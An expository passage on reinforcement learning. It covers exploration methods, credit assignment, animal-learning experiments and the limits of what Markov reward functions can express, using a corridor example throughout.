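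Two reward functions can therefore favor the same behavior but differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. With the same discount factor, a reward of 1 at the end of the corridor and a penalty of 1 per step rank all policies in the same order, so they mean the same thing by Abel and Ho's test. But with a table of zeros and 20 cells, the agent searches for two million steps on average under the end reward and for a few hundred at most under the step penalty. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists invariance and informativeness as separate properties of a good reward function. Invariance means that the best policies stay the same, and informativeness concerns how much the rewards speed up learning.

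When actions have random outcomes, an unlucky run can make a good action look worse than it is, and an agent that always picks the highest entry may never try that action again. Koenig left this case to future work. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online history of such proofs, Kearns and Singh showed in 1998 that polynomial experience can be enough in worlds with chance too, under a condition on how quickly the world mixes.

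### What a map would add

Without a map, the corridor learner can't plan a route to an action it hasn't tried. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons compared Q-learning with a learner that tries new actions in the same order but records where each one leads, then takes the shortest known route to the next untried action. The mapping learner never needs more steps than Q-learning. In one state space, it needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, while Q-learning can need on the order of $n^3$. With 101 states, their formulas give at most 3,974 steps with the map and, in the worst case, at least 62,475 without it.

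In other state spaces, a map reduces the number of steps very little. Koenig and Simmons describe one in which most actions lead backwards and any learner without prior knowledge may have to try them all. With 101 states, that can take 171,700 steps. After each mistake, the agent has to walk back through states it already knows, and a map doesn't shorten that walk. So no learner that starts without knowledge can guarantee reaching the goal in fewer than the order of $n^3$ steps across all state spaces. This is fairly good news for a designer with a very simple agent, because lacking a map adds far fewer steps than a badly chosen reward function can.

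### Bonuses for new places

An $n^3$ guarantee is useful when $n$ is 101, but not in a video game with so many possible screens that the agent hardly ever sees one twice. Optimistic starting values also help much less when a neural network replaces the table. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, tried them on five hard Atari games, and they helped in only one. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every screen, so lowering its estimate for a familiar screen also lowers its estimates for screens the agent has never seen.

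*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, became the standard test case. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. The deep Q-network that made Atari games a well-known test for learning programs scored 0 in the game.

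Many methods add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If the game pays $e_t$ at time $t$, the agent learns from $e_t + i_t$, where the bonus $i_t$ shrinks as the state becomes familiar. With a table, a simple choice is $i_t = 1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. When screens hardly ever repeat, the count would almost always be 0 or 1, so Bellemare and colleagues estimate one. They train a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compare the probability $\rho$ that it gives a screen before seeing it again with the probability $\rho'$ that it gives afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, the number of earlier visits would be

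$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If seeing a screen once raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the estimated number of earlier visits, $\hat{N}$, is about 1.9, even if the agent had never seen that exact screen before. The agent received a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 when $\hat{N}$ is 0 and about 0.05 when $\hat{N}$ is 1. Within 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent consistently got through 15 rooms.

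Burda and colleagues measure novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns from the agent's experience to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. Their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An agent rewarded only with the bonus still found more than half of the rooms.

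Rewarding novelty can leave the agent stuck, though. Some earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for failing to predict what it would see next, so it could end up watching a television showing static, which it can never predict. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in their version of the game, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. An agent with the older kind of bonus went back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict on which side of the doorway it would end up, and it averaged 400 points. The random network avoids this problem because its output for a given screen is always the same.

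The agent pursues the sum of the bonus and the designer's reward. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it started jumping back and forth over a moving skull and walking between laser gates. Dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they may have stayed rare in its experience and therefore kept earning a bonus. The bonus also did little to help the agent make long-term decisions. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but it gets points immediately for using keys on easier doors, and it rarely happened to save them.

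It is hard to say how much of the progress on this game came from the bonuses. Burda and colleagues note that about 2,500 points were possible without any special exploration method. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same, more modern agent. Each bonus led to a higher score than its inventors had reported, and the 2016 bonus did about as well as the newer ones, at 5,000 points. Better learning algorithms must therefore account for some of the improvement.

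### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute the limits of earlier methods to two failures. An agent can lose track of a promising place it has reached, and the actions it tries while exploring can keep it from getting back there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places, treating screens that look alike at low resolution as one place. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, acts at random from there and adds any new places it finds to the archive.

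In the corridor with resets, an agent that always went back to the furthest cell it had reached would need two attempts on average to advance one cell. It would reach the end after about 20 steps for $N = 10$ and 40 for $N = 20$, not counting the steps spent returning, even though its actions are as random as the wanderer's.

This search produces a sequence of actions that worked once. To turn this into a policy, Ecoffet and colleagues train a neural network in a second phase. It starts near the end of a successful sequence, learns to finish from there, and then starts from earlier and earlier points. The same approach worked for a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for succeeding. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a novelty bonus that used the same division into places. After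 both phases, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, take the idea further. Their program runs groups of copies of the game and plays each copy with short bursts of random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the most points. If several are tied, it restarts from the least familiar of their states, as measured by the prediction error of Burda and colleagues' two networks. The search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed this tie-breaker, so it still depends on novelty, but novelty is not part of the reward. The second phase trains the policy on the original rewards alone, so the policy is not trained to seek out skulls.

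These are average scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, from tests that were not identical:

| Player | Average score | Special help |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, as listed by *Go-Explore* (2019) | 0 | None |
| Deep Q-network with estimated visit counts, from the same list | 3,705 | Novelty bonus |
| Average human, according to Burda and colleagues | 4,753 | None |
| Burda and colleagues | 8,152 | Novelty bonus |
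| Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,791 | Saved game states |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | Saved game states |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | Saved game states, plus the agent's room, position, level and keys |

The highest score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. The search reached that score when it was given the features of the game that matter, such as the room number and the keys, and no longer had to distinguish places by their appearance.

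The best results depend on restoring saved states, which makes the methods less useful outside simulations. A real ant cannot be returned to the exact state it was in ten minutes ago, and Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that restoring arbitrary states is often impractical with physical machines. Recent progress on this game is more modest for agents that cannot return to saved states. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most bonus methods still fail to score, presumably because it gives them much less practice than the 2019 benchmark did. Its own bonus rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, so static soon stops earning a reward. With this bonus, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while the two-network bonus needed 50 million. *SLOPE* (2026), which gives optimistic guidance to an agent that learns a model of its world, found only moderate gains on the game over ten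 million steps. Mhammedi and Cohan still call efficient autonomous exploration "a major unsolved problem".

### Knowing what to look for

People don't need millions of steps to get out of the first room, because they see a key and a door and have a good idea what to do. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tried to build this kind of knowledge into a program in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). They call this theory-based reinforcement learning, because the program starts with a rough theory of how worlds work. It assumes that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them move by themselves or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when the last object of some kind disappears.

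The program, EMPA, treats each possible set of rules as a hypothesis. With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible sets. After each observation, EMPA uses Bayesian inference to judge which rules best explain what it has seen. To explore, it picks two kinds of object that it has never seen touch and plans how to bring them together, which can take many steps and serve no other purpose. Once it has inferred a possible way to win, it simulates future moves under the most probable rules and adds rewards in these simulations for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them.

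Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple video games, each with four to six levels, and compared it with 300 people. Twenty people played each game. The experimenters told them only which keyboard keys they could use and that they should work out the rules. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its shape. The experimenters measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was between one tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. A version of the deep Q-network was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games, and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22.

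In one game, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that opens the exit. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median human. The network won the first level as quickly as people did, but took 250,000 steps to get through the first two and did not solve the rest within a million steps.

This comparison measures the value of prior knowledge better than it measures the quality of the learning algorithms. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when a deep Q-network is still acting at random by design. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, whereas the network had to learn from the screen. EMPA's hypotheses were written in the same language as the games, so they always included the true rules or something close to them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that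 fits its theory less well. The most convincing evidence comes from their tests on EMPA itself. When they replaced its purposeful exploration with random actions and kept its other knowledge, it failed badly on many games, including those where the player has to do several things in order before getting any reward.

Large language models bring much broader prior knowledge to the same kind of problem. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, gives the player no rules, stated goal or rewards along the way. It scores programs by how few actions they need compared with people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score on the semi-private games as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra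 on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test set-up by December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled scores to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan, which is close to what EMPA does.

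A table of Q-values cannot represent a theory about keys and doors, so the designer has to use that knowledge when setting up the agent's training. The designer can fill in better starting values, add rewards along the way, or have the agent learn from a failed attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. Someone who already knows a way to the goal can also show it to the agent. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a robotics project, gives its simulated robots a sparse reward for success and supplies recorded demonstrations of the task so that the robots don't have to find the first success by chance.

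## How the agent learns the steps that lead to the reward

Suppose the corridor has $N = 10$, the learning rate is 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.99$. When the learner has just reached the far end for the first time, only the entry for going right in cell 9 is above zero, so the table has no information about how to get to cell 9.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it the biggest problem facing a reinforcement-learning agent. One solution is to wait until the end and then reward every action if the result was good, but some tasks have no clear end, and the agent may need a lot of memory. In the corridor, steps in the wrong direction would get as much credit as steps in the right one. Q-learning avoids the wait by judging an action partly by the value of the state it leads to.

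### Value moves back one cell per success

In the second episode, the agent wanders until it steps from cell 8 into cell 9. This step earns no reward, but cell 9 now has an entry of 0.5. The error is therefore $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, and the entry for going right in cell 8 rises to about 0.248. The agent then goes right from cell 9 and collects the reward again. In the third episode, the entry for going right in cell 7 rises in the same way.

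| Entry for going right | After 1 success | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 9 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| Cell 8 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.681 |
| Cell 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.306 |
| Cell 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |

The entry for right in cell 0 first rises above zero at the tenth success. It is then only about 0.0009, a thousandth of its eventual value of 0.914. The agent already walks straight to the goal, though, because the entry for right only has to be higher than the one for left. The first ten episodes take about 485 steps in total on average, 110 of them in the first episode, and every later episode takes ten steps. With $N = 100$, it would take 100 successes for value to reach the start.

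### A fading memory of recent actions

An eligibility trace speeds this up. The program keeps a second number $e(s,a)$ for each entry in the table, which measures how recently the agent took that action in that state. At every step, the program multiplies all these numbers by $\gamma\lambda$ and adds 1 to the one for the action just taken. Here $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the memory fades. The program then corrects the whole table at once:

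$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta\,e(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The error $\delta$ (delta) comes from the latest step. With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest action gets credit, as before. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the trace shrinks to 0.891 of its size at each step. If the agent walked straight to the goal on its first attempt, then on arrival the trace for going right in cell 0 would be $0.891^9 \approx 0.35$, and that action's entry would rise from 0 to about 0.18.

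An agent that wanders also leaves traces on its wrong steps. Suppose it reaches cell 9 and goes back to cell 8 twice before it steps into cell 10. The two steps back happened four actions and two actions before the last one, so the trace for going left in cell 9 is $0.891^4 + 0.891^2 \approx 1.42$, while the trace for going right there is only 1. After its first success, this agent would prefer to go left in cell 9, away from the goal. A common correction is to set the trace back to 1 each time the agent repeats an action in a cell, instead of adding 1. The most recent action in each cell then always has the highest trace. On the way to the goal, the agent must have gone right the last time it left each cell, so a single success is enough to make it walk straight there.

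Kaelbling and colleagues note that traces take more computation but often make learning considerably faster when $\lambda$ is large. The trace is a memory that only the learning rule uses, so the agent can't consult it when choosing an action.

### What discounting does to distant rewards

Value also shrinks as it moves back from the reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away counts as about 0.12, and one that is 50 steps away counts as about 0.005. A learner with an exact table can still act on such small values, but a small error could change its choice. In a corridor with $N = 51$, going right in cell 0 is worth 0.0052, and wasting a step by going left first is worth 0.0046, so an error of 0.0006 in either entry could reverse the choice. The agent would also prefer an immediate reward of 0.01 in cell 0 if taking it ended the episode. A larger reward at the far end would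 remove that preference, but going left first would still be worth nine tenths as much as going right.

The designer can raise $\gamma$, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that methods for computing values can then need many more rounds. The choice of $\gamma$ also affects which policy is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment with three possible first actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the second action is best, with a return of 59.0, compared with 16.2 for the first and 58.5 for the third. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the first is best. An agent that maximizes only its average reward in the long run should take the third.

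Long delays remain difficult for much larger learners. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on recorded experience of simulated robot tasks, using up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many existing methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. An update that looks one step ahead copies any error in the next state's value, so errors can build up along a long chain of updates, and more data didn't fix this. Shortening the chain, for instance by having each update look many steps ahead, gave better results.

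### Learning the route before there is a reason to take it

A learner with a model of its world can spread value along the corridor without walking it again. Kaelbling and colleagues describe Dyna, a design by Richard Sutton from around 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent records where the action led and what reward followed. It then picks some recorded actions at random and updates their entries from memory. Once the agent has tried both actions in every cell and reached the goal once, value takes about 20 of these updates on average to reach each further cell, because the agent picks at random from 20 entries and only one of them extends value to that cell. About 180 updates, which a computer finishes almost instantly, replace nine more trips.

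Such an agent can learn the route before it has found any reward, and rats seem to do this too. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Each rat had one trial a day (Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*) for 17 days (Macmillan's *Latent Learning*).

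The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, notes that the unfed rats also improved somewhat. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food, and after that it did slightly better. Tolman called this latent learning because the rats had learned the maze during the ten unfed days but hadn't shown it.

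An eligibility trace can also teach a whole route after one success, so the sudden improvement alone doesn't prove that the rats had a model. The comparison with the rats fed from the start is better evidence. They had also had one meal by day 2, but they needed many more days to reach the same level, so the ten unfed days must have taught the third group something. A table learner with a reward only at the end would have had only zeros in its table on day 11. The food in this experiment mostly gave the rats a reason to use what they knew, so it worked more like an offer than like reinforcement.

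It is less certain what the rats knew. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts the dispute between Tolman, who thought that rats learned a map, and psychologists who compared learning to a telephone switchboard that connects stimuli to responses, much as a Q-table does. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked the alley that rats had used to reach food and offered them 18 others. The rats most often chose one that seemed to head straight for the food. However, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies that tried to repeat this, found that only a few of their 46 experiments reproduced the main effect. It concludes that this design is poor evidence for shortcuts, though the wider case for maps in the brain rests on other findings. A record of which turn leads where, which is less detailed than such a map, would be enough to explain the latent-learning result.

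### Credit for the wrong action

An agent that learns with a Q-table or a trace doesn't check whether the reward would have come anyway. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes what may happen to an animal that learns like this. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed clear rituals. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

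Skinner thought that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, and so more likely to be doing it at the next meal. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. Once established, a ritual could last a long time. One bird was getting a meal every minute by the time the food stopped, and it then hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it more or less gave up.

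A simple program can get stuck in the same loop. Suppose it has a single state and several actions, considers only the immediate reward, and always picks the action with the highest entry. It receives a reward of 1 every 15 steps, whatever it does. The action it takes just before the first reward gets an entry of 0.5. That entry halves on every step without a reward, but after 14 such steps it is still about 0.00003, which is higher than the 0 for every other action. The program therefore repeats that action until the next reward raises its entry again, and it never tests whether the other actions would be followed by the same reward.

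Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer recorded 16 kinds of behaviour second by second. Soon after each meal, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. All of them eventually came to peck as the next meal approached, usually at the wall that held the feeder.

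In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening. They were most often doing this when the food came, so on Skinner's account the food should have strengthened this behavior. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag argue that food makes pigeons peck, and that the time since the last meal came to have the same effect because it predicted food. They admit that this does not explain every case, since other laboratories had seen birds keep up different rituals for long periods. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been things the birds did just after a meal, which food rarely rewards.

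Four birds are a small sample, but related experiments support the same conclusion. Staddon and Simmelhag cite a 1969 study by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking at a lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. If credit assignment alone determined their behavior, the birds should have stopped. A designer who trains an animal has to account for what it already tends to do around food, a complication that doesn't arise with the corridor learner.

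### Built-in assumptions about causes

Animals also have built-in assumptions about which causes go with which effects. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some rats then became ill from radiation or an injection, and others received a shock to the feet. When the experimenters later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

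Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might simply make rats wary of any new taste, and a shock might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats learning what caused either. In 1981, Miller and Domjan tested this by letting rats taste saccharin or see a flash of light once, followed by either illness or a shock. The next day, they gave each rat the other one, so all of these rats had experienced both illness and shock. The rats still almost completely avoided the taste if illness had followed it and the light if a shock had followed it. Miller and Domjan found no sign that the rats had learned to associate the taste with shock or the light with illness.

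Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when illness follows four to six hours later. According to Domjan, no other kind of learning has worked over so long a delay. A general-purpose trace would not work here. If it shrank to 0.891 of its size every second, it would be about $10^{-722}$ of its original size after four hours, and a trace slow enough to last would also give credit to everything else the rat had done in the meantime. The rat avoids this problem because it considers only tastes as possible causes of illness, or at least strongly favours them. This makes it very good at learning what not to eat, but a trainer would probably fail to teach it to connect illness with a light.

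### Bridging a delay with a click

Dog trainers often can't deliver food at the exact moment the dog does the right thing, so many use a clicker, a small noisemaker. They first follow the click with food many times. Then they click at the right moment and bring the food afterwards. In Q-learning terms, pairing the click with food gives a value to the state of having just heard a click. When a click follows a sit, the entry for sitting rises immediately, just as the entry in cell 8 rose because cell 9 had a value.

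A signal of this kind can greatly speed up learning when the delay is long enough. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which rats received food after a five-second delay. Rats that got an immediate signal that food was coming learned to tell two things apart in about 20 trials, while those without the signal needed a median of 580.

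The evidence for clickers in ordinary training is much weaker. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, trained shelter puppies to sit for longer and longer, to touch a cone from further and further away, and to touch particular wooden blocks. Each experiment had 75 to 90 puppies and compared food alone with food after a click and food after a spoken sound. The clicker was never significantly better than food alone, as one would expect if the food came so quickly that there was hardly any delay to bridge. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues found that piglets learned to fetch in fewer repetitions with a clicker than with a spoken "very good", but they had no food-only group, and their piglets had heard human voices since their first week.

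Researchers also disagree about how a click works. It might be a small reward in itself, mark which action earned the food, or fill the time until the food arrives. The value account above best fits the first explanation. *Function matters*, a review of the terminology, adds that trainers and laboratory researchers mean different things by a "bridging stimulus", so results from one field don't transfer directly to the other.

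### Where no reward can help

All these methods assume that the agent can tell apart the states in which it should act differently. Suppose that instead of a straight corridor, the agent is in a T-shaped maze. A light at the start is green if the food is in the left arm and red if it is in the right arm, and each colour comes up half the time. The agent then walks to the junction, which always looks the same, and turns left or right. If it turns left with probability $p$, its chance of finding the food is

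$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The value of $p$ makes no difference, so no policy for the junction does better than chance. With a reward of $r$, both entries for the junction average $r/2$, so raising the reward to 1,000 increases both equally. Eligibility traces can pass credit back to the start, but they don't help either, because the table has no entry for turning left at the junction after a green light.

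Storing one bit, the colour of the light, removes the limit. If the program adds the colour to the label of the junction, the table has four entries there instead of two. The entries for left after green and right after red rise towards $r$, the other two stay at zero, and the agent finds the food every time. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes a general kind of agent that covers both cases. Each agent has a finite number of internal states, a rule that updates its internal state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on that state. After training, the first maze agent's internal state amounts to what it currently sees, while the second agent's also includes the stored colour.

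Learning to use a memory bit is harder if the program doesn't fill it in automatically, because the agent then has to learn what to store when it sees the light. Storing the colour doesn't increase its reward until it turns according to the bit at the junction, and turning according to the bit doesn't help until the bit reliably reflects the colour. The reward therefore starts to reinforce either habit only after the agent has done some of the other by chance.

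In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), Whitehead and Ballard coined the term "perceptual aliasing" for the problem of different situations looking the same to an agent. They studied a simulated robot that could attend to only a few blocks at a time, and found that aliasing can also spoil what the agent learns in other situations.

For example, suppose cells 2 and 9 of the straight corridor have the same label. Going right earns 1 in cell 9 and is worth about 0.93 in cell 2, so the entry they share settles at around 0.97. The best entry in cell 4 is only 0.95, so from cell 3, going back to cell 2 looks better than going on to cell 4. An agent that has learned this moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until discounting lowers the shared entry enough for it to continue to the goal, which raises the entry again. Whitehead and Ballard solved this by having the robot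 avoid ambiguous views and look at something more informative. This is impossible in the T-maze, because nothing the agent could look at from the junction shows the colour of the light.

An agent without memory can sometimes do better by acting at random. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with an example of two situations that look the same to the agent. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second situation. In the second, action B gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the first. The wrong action gives a reward of -1 and leaves the agent where it is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts in the first situation and always chooses A has a return of -98. An agent that chooses by coin toss has an average return of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate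 between A and B, for a return of 100.

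## What a reward function can express and what it leaves open

The memoryless agent in the T-shaped maze failed because it had no good policy available. An agent that does have one can still miss it because of the rewards. For some tasks, no reward function singles out the behaviour the designer wants. For many others, a reward function works well in training but fits a different goal equally well, and the difference shows only when something changes.

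### Alice's task and Bob's rewards

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. Alice first decides on the task, then looks for a reward function that conveys it. She may know every detail of Bob's world, while Bob perceives only part of it and tries to maximize his reward.

In the simplest case, Alice divides Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable. She could also rank the policies, perhaps as great, good and bad, and leave some unranked. Or she could rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. That would let her ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or else get to a nearer subgoal in under twenty.

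A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy earns a higher return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues mostly use a stricter version, in which the acceptable policies must also earn equal returns. They consider only Markov reward functions, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. The corridor's reward function is also Markov.

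If Alice wants Bob to follow one particular policy, she can give a reward of 1 whenever he takes the action it prescribes and 0 otherwise. Any policy that behaves differently then earns less reward. But Alice has to know the right action in every state, and reinforcement learning was attractive because designers wouldn't need to know that. Cases where several policies would be acceptable are harder.

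### A task that no reward function expresses

Suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal probability at each step, whatever Bob does, and Bob presses a left or a right lever. Alice wants Bob to respond differently to the two colours and doesn't mind which lever he presses for which colour. Two of Bob's four policies are acceptable: left for red and right for green, or the reverse.

Let $V_{ij}$ be the return of the policy that presses lever $i$ for red and lever $j$ for green. The discount weights of all the steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and on average half of that total falls on each colour, so

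$$V_{ij} = w\left[R(\text{red},i) + R(\text{green},j)\right], \quad\text{where}\quad w = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Writing $L$ for left and $R$ for right in the subscripts, the two acceptable policies together earn

$$V_{LR} + V_{RL} = w\left[R(\text{red},L) + R(\text{green},R) + R(\text{red},R) + R(\text{green},L)\right] = V_{LL} + V_{RR}$$

Together, the two unacceptable policies use each of the four rewards once, as do the two acceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a higher total. No reward function can therefore express this task.

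Alice's task depends on the combination of Bob's two choices, but a Markov reward is assigned to each press separately. Abel and colleagues use a similar example with two states and two actions. They note that changing the discount factor or how one state follows another doesn't help. They also mention a more natural task with the same difficulty, in which an agent on a grid can move in any direction but must always keep to the same one.

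In practice, Alice can pick one of the acceptable policies and reward it. If she gives 1 for pressing left on red and 1 for pressing right on green, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ that policy earns 100, always pressing the same lever earns 50, and the other acceptable policy earns 0. Bob learns a policy Alice is happy with, even though an equally good one earns the least.

She could also give up the Markov restriction. Suppose the program that delivers the rewards stores Bob's presses and gives a reward of 1 whenever his lever differs from the last one he pressed for the other colour. Once both colours have appeared, both acceptable policies earn 1 on every press and the unacceptable ones earn nothing. Bob himself needs no memory, but the usual proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer apply. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* cites follow-up work from 2022 that resolves the two-state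 example in a related way, by adding to the state.

The stricter version fails more easily. Suppose Alice rules out only the policy of pressing right for both colours. She can't make the other three policies equally good and this one worse, because the equation above means that if those three tie, the fourth ties with them. But if she gives a reward of 1 for every left press, the three acceptable policies earn 100, 50 and 50, and the unacceptable one earns 0. This reward is probably good enough for most purposes, although Bob will learn to press left every time.

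Rewards also can't express preferences about what an agent would do in states it never reaches. In the corridor, a policy that goes left in cell 0 stays there forever. No reward function can make "left in cell 0 and right everywhere else" better than "left everywhere", because both produce the same behaviour. This limit seems much less worrying, since a designer rarely has a reason to care.

The 2021 theorem establishes only that some environments have an inexpressible task of this kind. Abel and Ho later summarised it as covering every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by rewarding exactly those. Inexpressible tasks aren't rare, though. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting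 they tried. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The sets were harder to express when the acceptable policies differed more from each other, as they do in the lamp task.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice doesn't need a new proof for each task, because Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. The algorithm relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on the reward for taking an action in a state is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The algorithm can calculate these weights before anyone has chosen the rewards.

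The algorithm then lists every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and put them ahead of every listed policy by the widest possible margin. Finding them is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If that margin is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, no reward function expresses the task. In the lamp task, the listed policies are the two that always press the same lever, and the equation above keeps the margin at zero.

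Checking only these neighbouring policies is enough because any policy can be turned into a best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the sequence of policies this produces must include one of the neighbours before it reaches an acceptable policy. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

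The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's list of policies, but the list can be long. Even the corridor with $N = 10$ has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies. The algorithm must also be able to use any numbers as rewards. If Alice can choose only from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

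Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance at each step of slipping sideways. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. Next to the fire, an agent following either policy never moves directly towards the goal, but moves in a safe direction until a slip carries it forward. In 50 runs, Q-learning with the designed rewards quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and -1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The fast learning was to be expected, since the algorithm had been given the acceptable policies and had built the rewards around them. The more useful result is that the usual rewards, which seem to mean "reach the goal and avoid the fire", didn't quite express what the designers wanted.

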